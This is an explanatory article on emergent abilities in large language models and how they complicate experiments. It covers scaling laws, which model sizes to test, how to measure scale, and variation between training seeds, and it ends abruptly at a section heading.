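# How emergent abilities affect the design and interpretation of experiments with large language models

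## What emergent abilities are and why they complicate experiments

An emergent ability is one that larger language models have, that smaller models of the same kind lack, and that nobody would have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The idea took its present form in 2022. It matters to anyone who runs or judges experiments on language models, because much of that work uses models smaller than the ones people want to know about. Researchers use small models because they are cheap to train, and because the large model may belong to a company that does not share it or may not exist yet.

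### Language models, scale and loss

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Developers first train the model on a very large body of general text, a stage called pretraining. Users then give it a task by prompting, which means writing the task as text for the model to continue. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example of translation, where the model continues the words "The Swahili translation of 'artificial intelligence' is". A few-shot prompt includes a few solved examples before the question and a one-shot prompt includes one, but neither changes the model itself.

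Scale means how large a model and its training are. Researchers measure it in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), tokens of training text, or training computation, which they count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates training computation at about six operations per parameter per token. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

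Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text that its developers held back from training. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over every token in the text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.1 gives 2.3, and a probability of 1 gives 0, so lower is better.

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as scale grew. A fitted formula of this sort, giving loss or task performance as a function of scale, is a scaling law. Theirs for the number of parameters N, when neither data nor training time is the bottleneck, is

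L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and increasing them tenfold multiplies it by 0.84. The formula is a fit to observations. Five years later, it was still unclear why the loss follows a power law, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025).

### The 2022 definition and two of its curves

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and adds that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a graph of score against scale, the score stays near chance up to some scale and then climbs well above chance. Some other definitions require evidence about a model's internal workings, but a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), *Emergent Abilities in Large Language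 Models*, found that academic work uses this one most.

Deciding whether an ability is emergent takes judgement. Wei and colleagues examined 210 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of tests for language models. Two of them sorted the tasks by hand, and they acknowledged that "near-random" is a subjective label. They listed 67 tasks as emergent, 58 on which the score rose smoothly with scale, and 45 on which no model beat chance. On most of the remaining 40, models beat chance but their scores did not correlate with scale. Emergence was therefore common in this collection, but most tasks did not show it. The type of task did not reliably predict emergence either, since a family of tasks named "simple arithmetic" went into the smooth group and one named "modified arithmetic" went into the emergent group.

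Arithmetic was one of the earliest examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports results on ten kinds of arithmetic problem, with 2,000 random problems of each kind. An answer counted only if all of it was right. The 13-billion-parameter version solved two-digit additions and subtractions about half the time and everything else less than 10% of the time. The 175-billion-parameter version got 100% on two-digit addition, 80.2% on three-digit addition and 94.2% on three-digit subtraction, but only 25–26% with four digits and 9–10% with five. Memorisation explains little of this, because a search of the training text found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions, and many wrong answers came from failing to carry a one, which looks like a calculation error.

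Wei and colleagues plotted results on a related BIG-Bench test, which mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, until scores rose at 2 × 10²² FLOP (13 billion parameters). Scores for LaMDA, a family of Google models, rose from near zero at 10²³ FLOP (68 billion parameters).

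The curve for Word in Context stays flat for longer. In this test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing gets half the items right. With a one-shot prompt, GPT-3 did no better than guessing at any size, and neither did Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, even at about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. With a few-shot prompt, GPT-3 reached about 55% on one set of items, but the advantage vanished on the official test set. In PaLM, another Google model family, the score jumped clearly above chance between the version with 62 billion parameters and the version with 540 billion, which was trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

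These figures apply to the models of their time. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports scores of 98.5% to 100% on simple addition for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and no extra arithmetic training. The test differs from the one used in 2020, but these models are smaller than the GPT-3 version that got two-digit sums right half the time. The general problem described in 2022 remains, but the model sizes are out of date.

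### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

The same year, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) contrasted this with the scaling laws in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. Developers can predict roughly what loss a larger model will reach on broad text, and lower loss tends to go with better results on the average task, but they cannot predict what the model will be able to do on a given task. The table shows the two side by side for GPT-3, with the loss calculated from the formula above.

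| Parameters | Training computation (FLOP) | Loss from the formula | Three-digit addition, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 2.78 | under 1% |
| 2.7 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 2.20 | under 1% |
| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 1.95 | 8% |
| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1.60 | 80% |

The values in the loss column are calculated from a formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted on smaller models and a different body of text, not measured on GPT-3. However, the contrast between loss and addition score does not depend on the exact losses. From 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, the predicted loss falls by 21% and the addition score does not change. From 13 billion to 175 billion, the predicted loss falls by 18% and the score rises from 8% to 80%.

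Ganguli and colleagues give two more cases. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions where guessing yields 25%, every version of DeepMind's Gopher model below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. In a group of Google models that write computer programs, the share of correct programs rose very little as the number of parameters grew a hundredfold, then went from 6% to 13% when it roughly doubled. This second jump is much milder than the one in the addition curve, and it is debatable whether both should be called emergent.

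A model's overall loss can be predictable even when its performance on a particular task is not, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text and any one task is a tiny part of it. Suppose the digits of sums make up one token in 100,000. If a model's probability for the right digit rose from 0.01 to nearly 1, its loss on those tokens would fall by about 4.6, but its overall loss would fall by only about 0.00005, too little to notice. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to forecast than conditions on a given day.

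### What "unpredictable" can mean

People who call emergent abilities unpredictable may have any of three claims in mind, and the claims do not stand or fall together.

One claim about emergent abilities is that scores jump, rather than climb gradually, as models get larger. Researchers dispute this. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the definition alongside an objection from Schaeffer and colleagues, who argue that the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Berti and colleagues find the objection weaker than it seems and cite several studies in which jumps remained after the scoring method changed.

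Another claim is that nobody can predict the model size at which the rise will begin. This can be true even of a gradual rise. The size can also differ between families of models. On the arithmetic test above, LaMDA needed about five times as much computation as GPT-3 before its performance rose. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance where GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not, although PaLM had used less computation than either. Wei and colleagues suggested better training data and differences in design as likely reasons, but noted that nobody had tested each difference separately. They warned that the scale of emergence is "not an immutable property of the ability".

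Two training runs can use the same design, size and data, differ only in their seed (the random starting point), and end with different abilities. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models on addition and found that at some sizes the runs split into a group that could handle longer sums than those in training and a group that could not. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each, and found that abilities appear abruptly during training, at a time that depends partly on chance. Scaling curves usually include only one run per size, so they cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of chance.

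Different causes of a jump in performance call for different changes to the experiment. If the jump comes from the scoring, a finer score helps, but it doesn't fill gaps between the model sizes tested. Testing more sizes narrows down where the rise begins, but with only one run per size, the answer may change with the random seed.

### What goes wrong in an experiment

Every experiment with large language models has a target model, the model its conclusion has to cover. The target is often larger than any model the researcher tests. A test gives a null result when it finds no ability, or no effect of a method. Emergence makes it harder to draw conclusions about the target from a null result on the tested models.

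A small model may lack the ability a researcher wants to study. For example, a researcher in 2020 might have wanted to know which wording of an addition problem helps a model most, but had only the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. That model would have answered fewer than 20 of 2,000 three-digit additions correctly. Both wordings would have scored at or near the floor, the lowest score the test can register, so the comparison would have shown almost nothing, even if one wording was much better for a model that can add.

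Whether a method helps can also depend on the size of the model. In the results that Wei and colleagues collected, chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, overtook ordinary prompting only at about 100 billion parameters. Further training on tasks phrased as instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse, but helped at around 100 billion. A group with an 8-billion-parameter model could therefore have run a sound experiment and reported that this training does harm, which would have been correct for its own model but not for much larger ones. Another group soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design, so the 100-billion figure did not apply to all models.

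The chosen range of sizes may also miss the change. GPT-3 is a series of eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, built alike except for their scale. A study that stopped at the fifth model, with 2.7 billion parameters, would have found that accuracy on three-digit addition stayed below 1%, with no reason to expect anything else from larger models. Even in the full series, most of the rise falls between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, a more than thirteenfold increase with no models in between. With newer models, the range can start too high. If the smallest model in a family already adds almost perfectly, the change took place at some smaller size, and the experiment shows only near-perfect scores.

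A model's failure at a task may also say little about larger models. Ganguli and colleagues raised this concern about safety research, where studies of harmful behaviour in smaller models may not reflect what happens in larger ones. GPT-3, for example, failed the Word in Context test. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* suggested that a possible cause was GPT-3's design, since it reads text in one direction only, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both. This was a sensible guess, but PaLM later passed the test while also reading in one direction. PaLM differed from GPT-3 in other ways too, so size need not be the whole explanation, but the proposed change of design was not necessary. GPT-3's failure fitted an unsuitable design and too small a model equally well, and the training run that decided between these explanations used about eight times GPT-3's computation.

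## Choosing which model sizes to test

The model sizes an experiment needs depend on the claim it has to support, so the claim is worth writing down before choosing any models. GPT-3's failure on Word in Context supported a claim about GPT-3, but not the broader claim that models that read in one direction cannot do the task. PaLM's later success disproved the broader claim. Testing more of the smaller GPT-3 models would not have exposed the mistake.

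### Five kinds of claim and the sizes they need

Testing one model, of any size, can be enough to show that some model can do X. A clear success on items the model could not have memorised proves the claim, while a failure leaves it undecided because another model may succeed. The sensible choice is therefore the most capable model available, even if its size is undisclosed. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) consider a closed model, which takes in text and returns text through a hidden procedure, sufficient for this kind of existence proof.

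Testing a claim that language models cannot do a task requires the most capable models available, and small ones add almost no evidence. Even then, the evidence covers only the models tested. In the results that Wei and colleagues collected, no GPT-3 model of any size beat guessing on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model answers questions truthfully. The small Gopher models did not either, but the largest, with 280 billion parameters, scored more than 20 points above chance, although it was trained with only about 1.6 times as much computation as the largest GPT-3. The test's designers had chosen questions that GPT-3 models tended to get wrong, which may explain part of the difference. A conclusion limited to GPT-3 models and the prompt used would have remained true, but a general claim that language models cannot do the task would have been disproved within months.

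Testing whether an ability improves with scale requires a series of models built alike except for their scale. Two sizes can show a difference in performance but not the shape of the trend, and both may score at the floor or both near perfect. To show a rise, the series needs at least one size at the floor and two or more above it. In practice this means testing four or five sizes, because researchers don't know beforehand which size will be the first to score above the floor.

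To test whether one method beats another, researchers need model sizes that can do the task with at least one of the methods. Steele and Katz (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, gave models documents in which the answer depended on combining facts from different places, such as a relative's name and a birth year. They compared a model working alone with a team of three agents running on the same model. With LLaMA-3 8B, the team raised the number of solved tasks from 5 of 15 to 12 of 15. With LLaMA-2 13B, the number rose from 1 to 3, which could easily be luck. LLaMA-2 13B is larger but weaker, so the result depended on whether the model could do the task at all. One usable size is not enough if the target model is larger than the one tested, because the ranking of two methods can reverse with scale.

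To test a claim that an ability works by a particular mechanism, researchers need a model that has the ability, is small enough to analyze, and has parameters open to inspection. They also need at least one larger model as a check. Michaelov and colleagues rule out closed models for this work, and add that even open weights may not be enough without the training data. In *Pythia* (2023), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and tested whether they did better on questions whose terms were common in the training text. This link appeared about 45% of the way through training in models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, but was largely absent in smaller ones. A researcher who had studied only the 1.4-billion-parameter model would have had good reason to dismiss it. Other findings hold over a much wider range of sizes. *Language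 Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) bases the conclusion in its title partly on Pythia models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

### Spacing, range and a size held back

Model sizes should be spaced by equal ratios, because the effect of scale depends on the ratio between sizes. In the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95 whether the model starts with 1 billion or 35 billion. Four models spanning 1 to 70 billion parameters would then have about 1, 4, 17 and 70 billion. Equal differences would give 1, 24, 47 and 70 billion, which puts three models within a factor of three of each other and leaves none between 1 and 24 billion.

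If R is the ratio of the largest size to the smallest, and r the ratio between neighbours, the number of models is

n = 1 + ln R / ln r

For R = 70, steps of four need four models, steps of three need about five, and steps of two need seven or eight. The step size r limits how precisely the experiment can locate the start of a rise in score. Steps of four, for example, can place it only within a fourfold range of model sizes. It therefore often makes sense to begin with wide steps and then add sizes where the score changes.

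The largest model tested should be as close in size to the target model as the budget allows, even though training it costs more than training all the others combined when each model is at least twice the size of the one before. Without a model near the target size, the conclusion rests on extrapolation. Steele and Katz fitted an S-shaped curve to their scores and got a threshold of about 50 billion parameters, but their own models in the fit used 8, 12 and 13 billion parameters per token, and the only point above the threshold was a 70-billion-parameter result from other people's work. They call the estimate highly speculative and note that testing it would require models with between 30 and 70 billion parameters.

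Experimenters should leave one model size out when fitting a trend to the scores, and record the score the trend predicts for that size before testing it. The largest size is the best one to leave out, because the conclusion will usually extend to even larger models. Leaving out a middle size checks only whether the curve is smooth between the neighbouring sizes.

If researchers had held back GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter model to test a prediction of its three-digit addition score, they would have learned that the flat trend of the smaller models had ended, but not how far the score would rise at 175 billion parameters. Even a successful prediction supports the trend up to the held-back size, but not far beyond it.

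### A worked example: an ability that appears between 8 and 70 billion

Suppose a test has four options per question, so guessing gives 25%, and enough questions to make random error negligible. Four models built the same way at different sizes would get the scores below. The numbers are invented, but the pattern resembles MMLU results in 2022, when models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average and the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla did much better.

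| Parameters | Score | Experimenter with 1, 3 and 8 billion | Experimenter with 1, 8 and 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | tests it | tests it |
| 3 billion | 26% | tests it | does not |
| 8 billion | 27% | tests it | tests it |
| 70 billion | 65% | does not | tests it |

An experimenter who tests models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters sees a gain of two points for an eightfold increase in size. Extending that line to 70 billion parameters gives a score of about 29%. The results show only that models up to 8 billion parameters have almost no sign of the ability on this test. It would be wrong to conclude that scale barely helps or that models of this kind lack the ability.

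The experimenter who tests models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters also has only three results, but can report that the ability is present at 70 billion and almost absent at 8 billion. The rise could begin anywhere in that roughly ninefold range. The three results fit both a jump at 60 billion and a steady climb from 10 billion. The most informative size to add is about 24 billion, the geometric mean of 8 and 70 billion. A score near 25% there would put most of the rise between 24 and 70 billion, while a score of 45% would show that the rise had begun below 24 billion and was at least partly gradual.

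Neither set of sizes suits every claim. Models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters are all unusable for comparing two prompting methods, and in the set of 1, 8 and 70 billion, only the largest is usable. Sizes of 24, 40 and 70 billion would be much better for that comparison, but they would be a poor choice for showing that small models lack the ability.

### What to put on the horizontal axis

Wei and colleagues plotted most of their curves against training computation, but cautioned that no single measure captures all aspects of scale. The choice of measure can change where an ability appears to emerge. Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, and Chinchilla, with 70 billion, were trained with similar amounts of computation, about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Both do well on MMLU, so the ability appears at about the same point in the two families when results are plotted against computation, but at a fourfold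 difference in size when they are plotted against parameters.

Parameter count is the easiest measure to find, but it leaves out the training data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI systems, estimates in *Open-weight models* that training data per active parameter in these models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, two models with the same number of active parameters released two years apart would differ almost tenfold in training computation.

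The range of model sizes in an experiment depends on which parameters are counted. Every model includes a table with an entry for each token in its vocabulary, and this table makes up a much larger share of a small model than of a large one. Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving it out of the count. Without it, the Pythia model labelled 70M has only 19 million parameters, and the one labelled 12B has 11.3 billion. The larger model is 171 times the size of the smaller one according to the labels, but about 600 times the size when the tables are excluded.

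Mixture-of-experts models also complicate the choice of size because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Steele and Katz argue that these active parameters predict reasoning performance better than the total, but their evidence is thin. Their models with 2.4, 8, 12 and 13 billion active parameters solved 27%, 80%, 53% and 20% of the harder tasks, respectively, with the team of agents. Performance did not rise steadily with total parameters either, and the models also differed in age and training.

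Training computation reflects both parameter count and the amount of training data, so it is the better default measure of size for models of similar design and age. But it does not account for improvements in data quality and training methods. For example, Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models lists GPT-4, from March 2023, at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, at 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3.2 used a fifth of the computation but scores 20 points higher on Epoch's general index of capability.

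Pretraining loss is useful because it reflects what the model learned, whatever mix of size and data produced it. However, losses are comparable only on the same held-out text and between models that divide it into tokens in the same way. Two models with equal loss may also have learned different things. Berti and colleagues conclude that loss predicts abilities on many tasks, but that the link can break down completely when the task differs from the training text.

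A general capability score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines results from many benchmarks. Researchers can use it to place models of unknown size on one axis and test whether an ability appears at a certain level of general capability. It cannot show that scale caused the ability, because a better score may come from better data or further training after pretraining. If the index includes the ability under study, the comparison is partly circular. The score also depends on how the benchmarks were run. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, points out that ECI relies on simple, standardised set-ups, while developers train their models to work with more elaborate software tools.

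Models released at different times differ in many ways besides size. RedMonk (2026), an analyst firm, reports that a Llama model with 7 billion parameters scored 15% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, in July 2023, while a Granite model with 8 billion scored 93% in May 2026. A plot of these scores against release date would show a steep rise, even though model size hardly changed. The cause could be more data, better data, new training methods or training text that contained the test questions. Release dates are useful for forecasting when an ability will become common, but not for estimating the model size it requires, about which they provide very little evidence.

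### Research ladders and released families

The builders of a research ladder keep everything except scale as constant as they can. Biderman and colleagues trained all the Pythia models on about 300 billion tokens of the same text in the same order, and released 154 snapshots of each model from different points in training. They used the same design for every size even where they expected it to hurt the smaller models, though it did not. Other researchers have since trained each size from 14 to 410 million parameters with nine more random seeds.

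Because every model was trained on the same amount of data, the 70-million-parameter model had about 4,300 training tokens per parameter and the 12-billion-parameter model only 25. The small models are therefore much closer to the best performance possible at their size. The limited range of sizes is a bigger problem. The 12-billion-parameter model used about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP, roughly the amount at which GPT-3's arithmetic scores began to rise and about a thousandth of Epoch's figure for GPT-4. No model in the suite will show an ability that needs more compute than that.

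Companies that release models in several sizes often build the small ones by pruning, which removes parts of a large model after training, and distillation, which trains the smaller model to reproduce the probabilities that a larger one gives to each possible next token. The sizes in the worked example happen to match those of Meta's Llama models. Meta (2024) presented the versions with 1 and 3 billion parameters as lightweight models for mobile devices. Meta made them by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, as The Decoder's *Meta's new Llama 3.2 brings tiny models to mobile devices* reports. It then trained them on the outputs of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, according to the model description that NVIDIA hosts. The four models therefore differ in how they were made as well as in size, because the two smaller ones were derived from the two larger ones.

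This can make small models look unusually strong. The company Mistral pruned and distilled a model with 24 billion parameters into three smaller ones, and *Ministral 3* (2026) compares all four:

| Model | MATH (maths problems) | TriviaQA (factual questions) | MathVista (maths with images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, 24 billion | 55.8 | 79.3 | 51.3 |
| 14 billion | 67.6 | 74.9 | 43.6 |
| 8 billion | 62.6 | 68.1 | 35.7 |
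| 3 billion | 60.1 | 59.2 | 23.3 |

Judged by the MATH column alone, size hardly matters and the largest model is the worst. This is probably because the smaller models were trained further after pruning and the parent was not. Scores on TriviaQA and MathVista fall as the models get smaller, as expected. MATH scores differ even more between model families. In the same test set-up, Mistral's 3-billion-parameter model scored 60.1, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 scored 40.5 and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 29.4, a range of about 31 points. Going from 3 to 14 billion parameters within Mistral's family changes the score by 7.5 points.

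Pruning can also remove an ability. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) examines a 4-billion-parameter model made from Llama 3.1 by removing a block of consecutive layers and then distilling the result on about 94 billion tokens. It scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the original's score, and only a third of the original's score on a programming test. Someone who took it for an ordinary small model might conclude that 4 billion parameters are too few for these problems. The Mistral results make that conclusion doubtful, although they come from different tests.

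Comparing models by training computation does not solve the problem, because it is unclear which computation to count. *Small LLMs* (2026) compares models of equal size with different training histories. For one of them, the researchers took a larger model trained on 200 billion tokens, removed whole layers to prune it by half, and trained the result on another 50 billion. It scored 68.0 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage. A model trained from scratch scored 61.9 after 50 billion tokens and 70.6 after 250 billion. The pruned model looks very efficient if only its last 50 billion tokens are counted. If the larger model was twice the size, including its training makes the total computation nine times as large. The model trained from scratch on 250 billion tokens scored higher with little more than half that total.

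Experimenters often have to use released model families to test the sizes they need. Before using one, they should find out which models the company pruned or distilled and how many tokens each was trained on. Repeating the test in another family also helps. If the ability appears at 8 billion parameters in one family and at 70 billion in the other, size alone cannot explain it.

### Closed models and reasoning effort

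Companies rarely publish the size of their closed models. Epoch's table lists GPT-5's training compute as 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP but marks the figure as speculative, and it has no figure for GPT-5 mini or GPT-5 nano. Their ECI scores are 150, 146 and 141, so the order is clear, but the ratios between their sizes are unknown, as is whether the smaller ones were distilled from the larger. Results from the three models can therefore support a statement such as "the ability appears in the larger versions", but not one about parameter counts.

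Michaelov and colleagues describe three further problems with closed models. First, a company may change a model without changing its name. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each had a March 2023 version and a June 2023 version, and scores on a test of recognising prime numbers differed by as much as 60% between two versions of the same model. This is reason enough to record the exact version and date of every test. Second, a closed product may contain hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator, so a correct answer in arithmetic may not come from the language model itself. Third, a closed product usually returns only text, without the probability of each possible answer, so researchers can't calculate some of the scores that reveal partial ability.

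Recent models vary in reasoning effort as well as size. They write out their reasoning before they answer, and the user can often set how much of it they do. Epoch's table lists GPT-5.5 at low and at extra-high effort with the same ECI of 158.2, because the index gives one score per model. But effort can have a large effect on a particular ability. The Decoder reports tests by Lyptus Research in which GPT-5.3 Codex could handle hacking tasks that take a human 3.1 hours when it could use 2 million tokens, and tasks that take a human 10.5 hours when it could use 10 million. Lyptus measured a trend in which this task length doubled every 5.7 months, and at that rate it would take about ten months for new models to bring the same gain.

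A comparison between model sizes should hold reasoning effort fixed or, better, test every size at several levels of effort. Four sizes at three levels make twelve combinations and can show whether a smaller model reaches the same score as a larger one when it reasons for longer. The levels should be set in tokens, since "high" effort in one model may mean something different in another. If the small models run at low effort and the large one at high effort, an ability may seem to emerge with size when it depends mostly on effort.

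### What researchers outside the large companies can test

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January. For each day, its analysts took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag was six months under a stricter rule that required the open-weight model to have the higher score. The average difference in scores was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5.1 from November 2025 and GPT-5.2 from December.

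Four months is probably an underestimate. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on benchmarks with secret questions, and that companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The delay also depends on the ability. For hacking, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, and Epoch estimated six to seven months in October 2026.

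When an ability first appears in a closed model, outside researchers can often study it in an open-weight model later the same year, with full access to the parameters. They do not always need their own hardware. Michaelov and colleagues mention two public services, NDIF in the United States and eDIF in Europe, that give researchers access to the inner workings of large open-weight models. A claim that language models cannot do something is harder to support by testing only open-weight models, because closed models may have been able to do it for months.

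Access to open-weight models near the frontier also does not give researchers a controlled series of model sizes. Kimi K3, which Tunguz (2026) lists among the open-weight releases of July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 200 times as many as the largest Pythia model, and differs from it in nearly every other respect. Outside researchers can test whether an ability exists near the frontier, and they can test how abilities change with size under controlled conditions up to 12 billion parameters. To connect these two kinds of results, most have to rely on released model families, despite their differences in data and training.

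## How many training runs each size needs

Most scaling studies train only one model at each size, because a second run doubles the compute and seems to repeat the same experiment. This does little harm when researchers are measuring pretraining loss, which changes smoothly with scale and varies fairly little between seeds, but it is risky for emergent abilities, because at some sizes the seed alone can determine whether a model has the ability.

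### Scores that fall into two groups

Zhao and colleagues used 200 seeds at each size in their addition experiment. They trained the models on sums with up to 35 digits and tested them on sums with 40. They made the models larger by adding either layers or attention heads, the parts of a network that select which earlier tokens to use. The smallest models all failed. The split between successful and failed runs appeared suddenly, at three layers or two heads per layer. As the models grew further, the share of runs scoring above 20% rose gradually, and so did the average score of those runs.

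The shape of the scaling curve depends on how the experimenter summarises the runs. The average over all 200 seeds rises fairly smoothly, while the most common score stays low and then jumps at a larger model size than the one at which some runs first succeed. A single run's score is usually close to the most common one, so an experimenter with one run per size would probably see a jump and overestimate the size the ability needs.

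If half the runs score 0% and half score 90%, the average is 45%, and no run is anywhere near it. Reporting the share of runs that succeeded and the average score of those runs is more informative. In a second task, Zhao and colleagues used 250 seeds to train models to count upwards, with sequences of up to 30 numbers in training and 60 in the test. As the models got wider, the average score first fell and then rose. The successful runs got steadily better with width, but fewer runs succeeded at the middle widths. Someone who saw only the averages would have concluded that widening a small model makes it worse at counting.

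The researchers also drew a separate scaling curve for each seed number on the counting task. One curve jumped and another rose almost in a straight line, even though the data and settings were the same. These two were the most extreme of the 250 curves, so they show that such differences can happen but not how often they do. Using the same seed number at every size does not make the runs comparable, because the starting values it produces in a small network have no meaningful relation to those it produces in a larger one.

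Hundreds of full training runs would take too much compute for large models, so Zhao and colleagues retrained existing ones. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, and trained the models again on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mix, the smaller model's scores split into a group near 0% and a group at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. A score near zero means that the model did not answer in the required format. The larger model scored around 25% or better every time. The split in the smaller model remained when the researchers measured the probability of the right answer, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot fully explain it. However, the experiment measures how reliably a partly randomized model relearns to answer multiple-choice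 questions, which may differ from how much full training runs vary.

Larger models can vary more between training runs than smaller ones. In a test of English grammar with 80 seeds per setting, models had to turn statements into questions. Their training examples fitted both the correct rule and a simpler wrong one. Three-layer models' scores clustered around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently.

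### An ability learned early, late or never

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports results for Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters, trained on ordinary text with ten runs per size. In its repetition task, the model reads a string, then the same string without its last token, and has to supply that token. By the end of training, all ten runs could do this at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. At the smaller sizes, only some runs learned it.

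The successful runs also differed in timing. The researchers searched the saved snapshots of each run for the first one that gave the right answer. Larger models reached it earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between seeds. Within a run, the probability of the right token stayed very small and then jumped between two neighbouring snapshots. A run that fails at the end of training may therefore only be slow, and training it for longer is one way to check. Testing more snapshots of the same run shows when it learned something, but is not a substitute for training with a new seed.

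To find out what had changed at the jump, the researchers transplanted attention patterns, the weights a head gives to each earlier token. They ran the test string through the first snapshot that had the ability and recorded every head's pattern. They ran the same string through the preceding snapshot, made one head at a time use its recorded pattern, and measured how much the probability of the right token rose. Transplanting the patterns of the 16 most influential heads together closed most of the gap between the two snapshots. One of these heads attended to the previous token and another to the token the model had to copy.

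The earlier snapshot could therefore do most of the task once it had the right attention patterns. This suggests why chance matters so much. A useful pattern picks out a few tokens among many, and training makes little progress until some heads learn it. Experiments on artificial tasks support this explanation. In one, a model made no progress in 10,000 training steps, but learned almost at once when the researchers pushed its heads towards the correct pattern. The evidence from ordinary text is narrower, covering simple tasks in models with under a billion parameters. Most of the tests used a single string per task, although different strings for the same task became solvable at different times.

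### How many runs it takes to find an ability

Suppose that a share p of all possible runs at some size would acquire the ability. The probability that n independent runs all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

and to bring this below 5%, n must be greater than ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

| Share of runs that acquire the ability | One run misses it | Three runs all miss it | Runs needed to bring this under 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
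| 10% | 90% | 73% | 29 |
| 30% | 70% | 34% | 9 |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 5 |
| 80% | 20% | 1% | 2 |

If 30% of seeds acquire the ability, there is a 70% chance that one run misses it and a 34% chance that three runs all miss it. The chance that every run misses it is still 5.8% with eight runs and falls to 4.0% with nine.

Researchers do not know p in advance, but they can use the results of their runs to estimate its limits. After n failures and no successes, the data are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any p up to 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This upper limit is 95% after one failure, 63% after three and 26% after ten. Ten successes out of ten, as in the repetition task at 160 million parameters, are compatible with a p as low as 74%.

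By the same arithmetic, a gradual change can look like a sharp threshold. Suppose 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% of runs acquire an ability at four increasing model sizes, and an experimenter trains one model at each size. In 71% of such experiments, the smaller models would fail and the larger ones succeed, with a clean jump between them. Most experimenters would therefore report a threshold, but they would disagree about where it is, because the jump would come at the second size in 15% of all experiments, at the third in 34% and at the fourth in 23%. In another 25%, the ability would appear at one size and be missing at a larger one. In the remaining 4%, all four runs would succeed or all would fail.

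Finding an ability takes fewer runs than showing that models of one size acquire it more often than models of another. If three of ten runs succeed at one size and eight of ten at the next, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives p = 0.07, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. With 20 runs at each size and the same success rates, p falls to 0.004.

### Where a few seeds are enough

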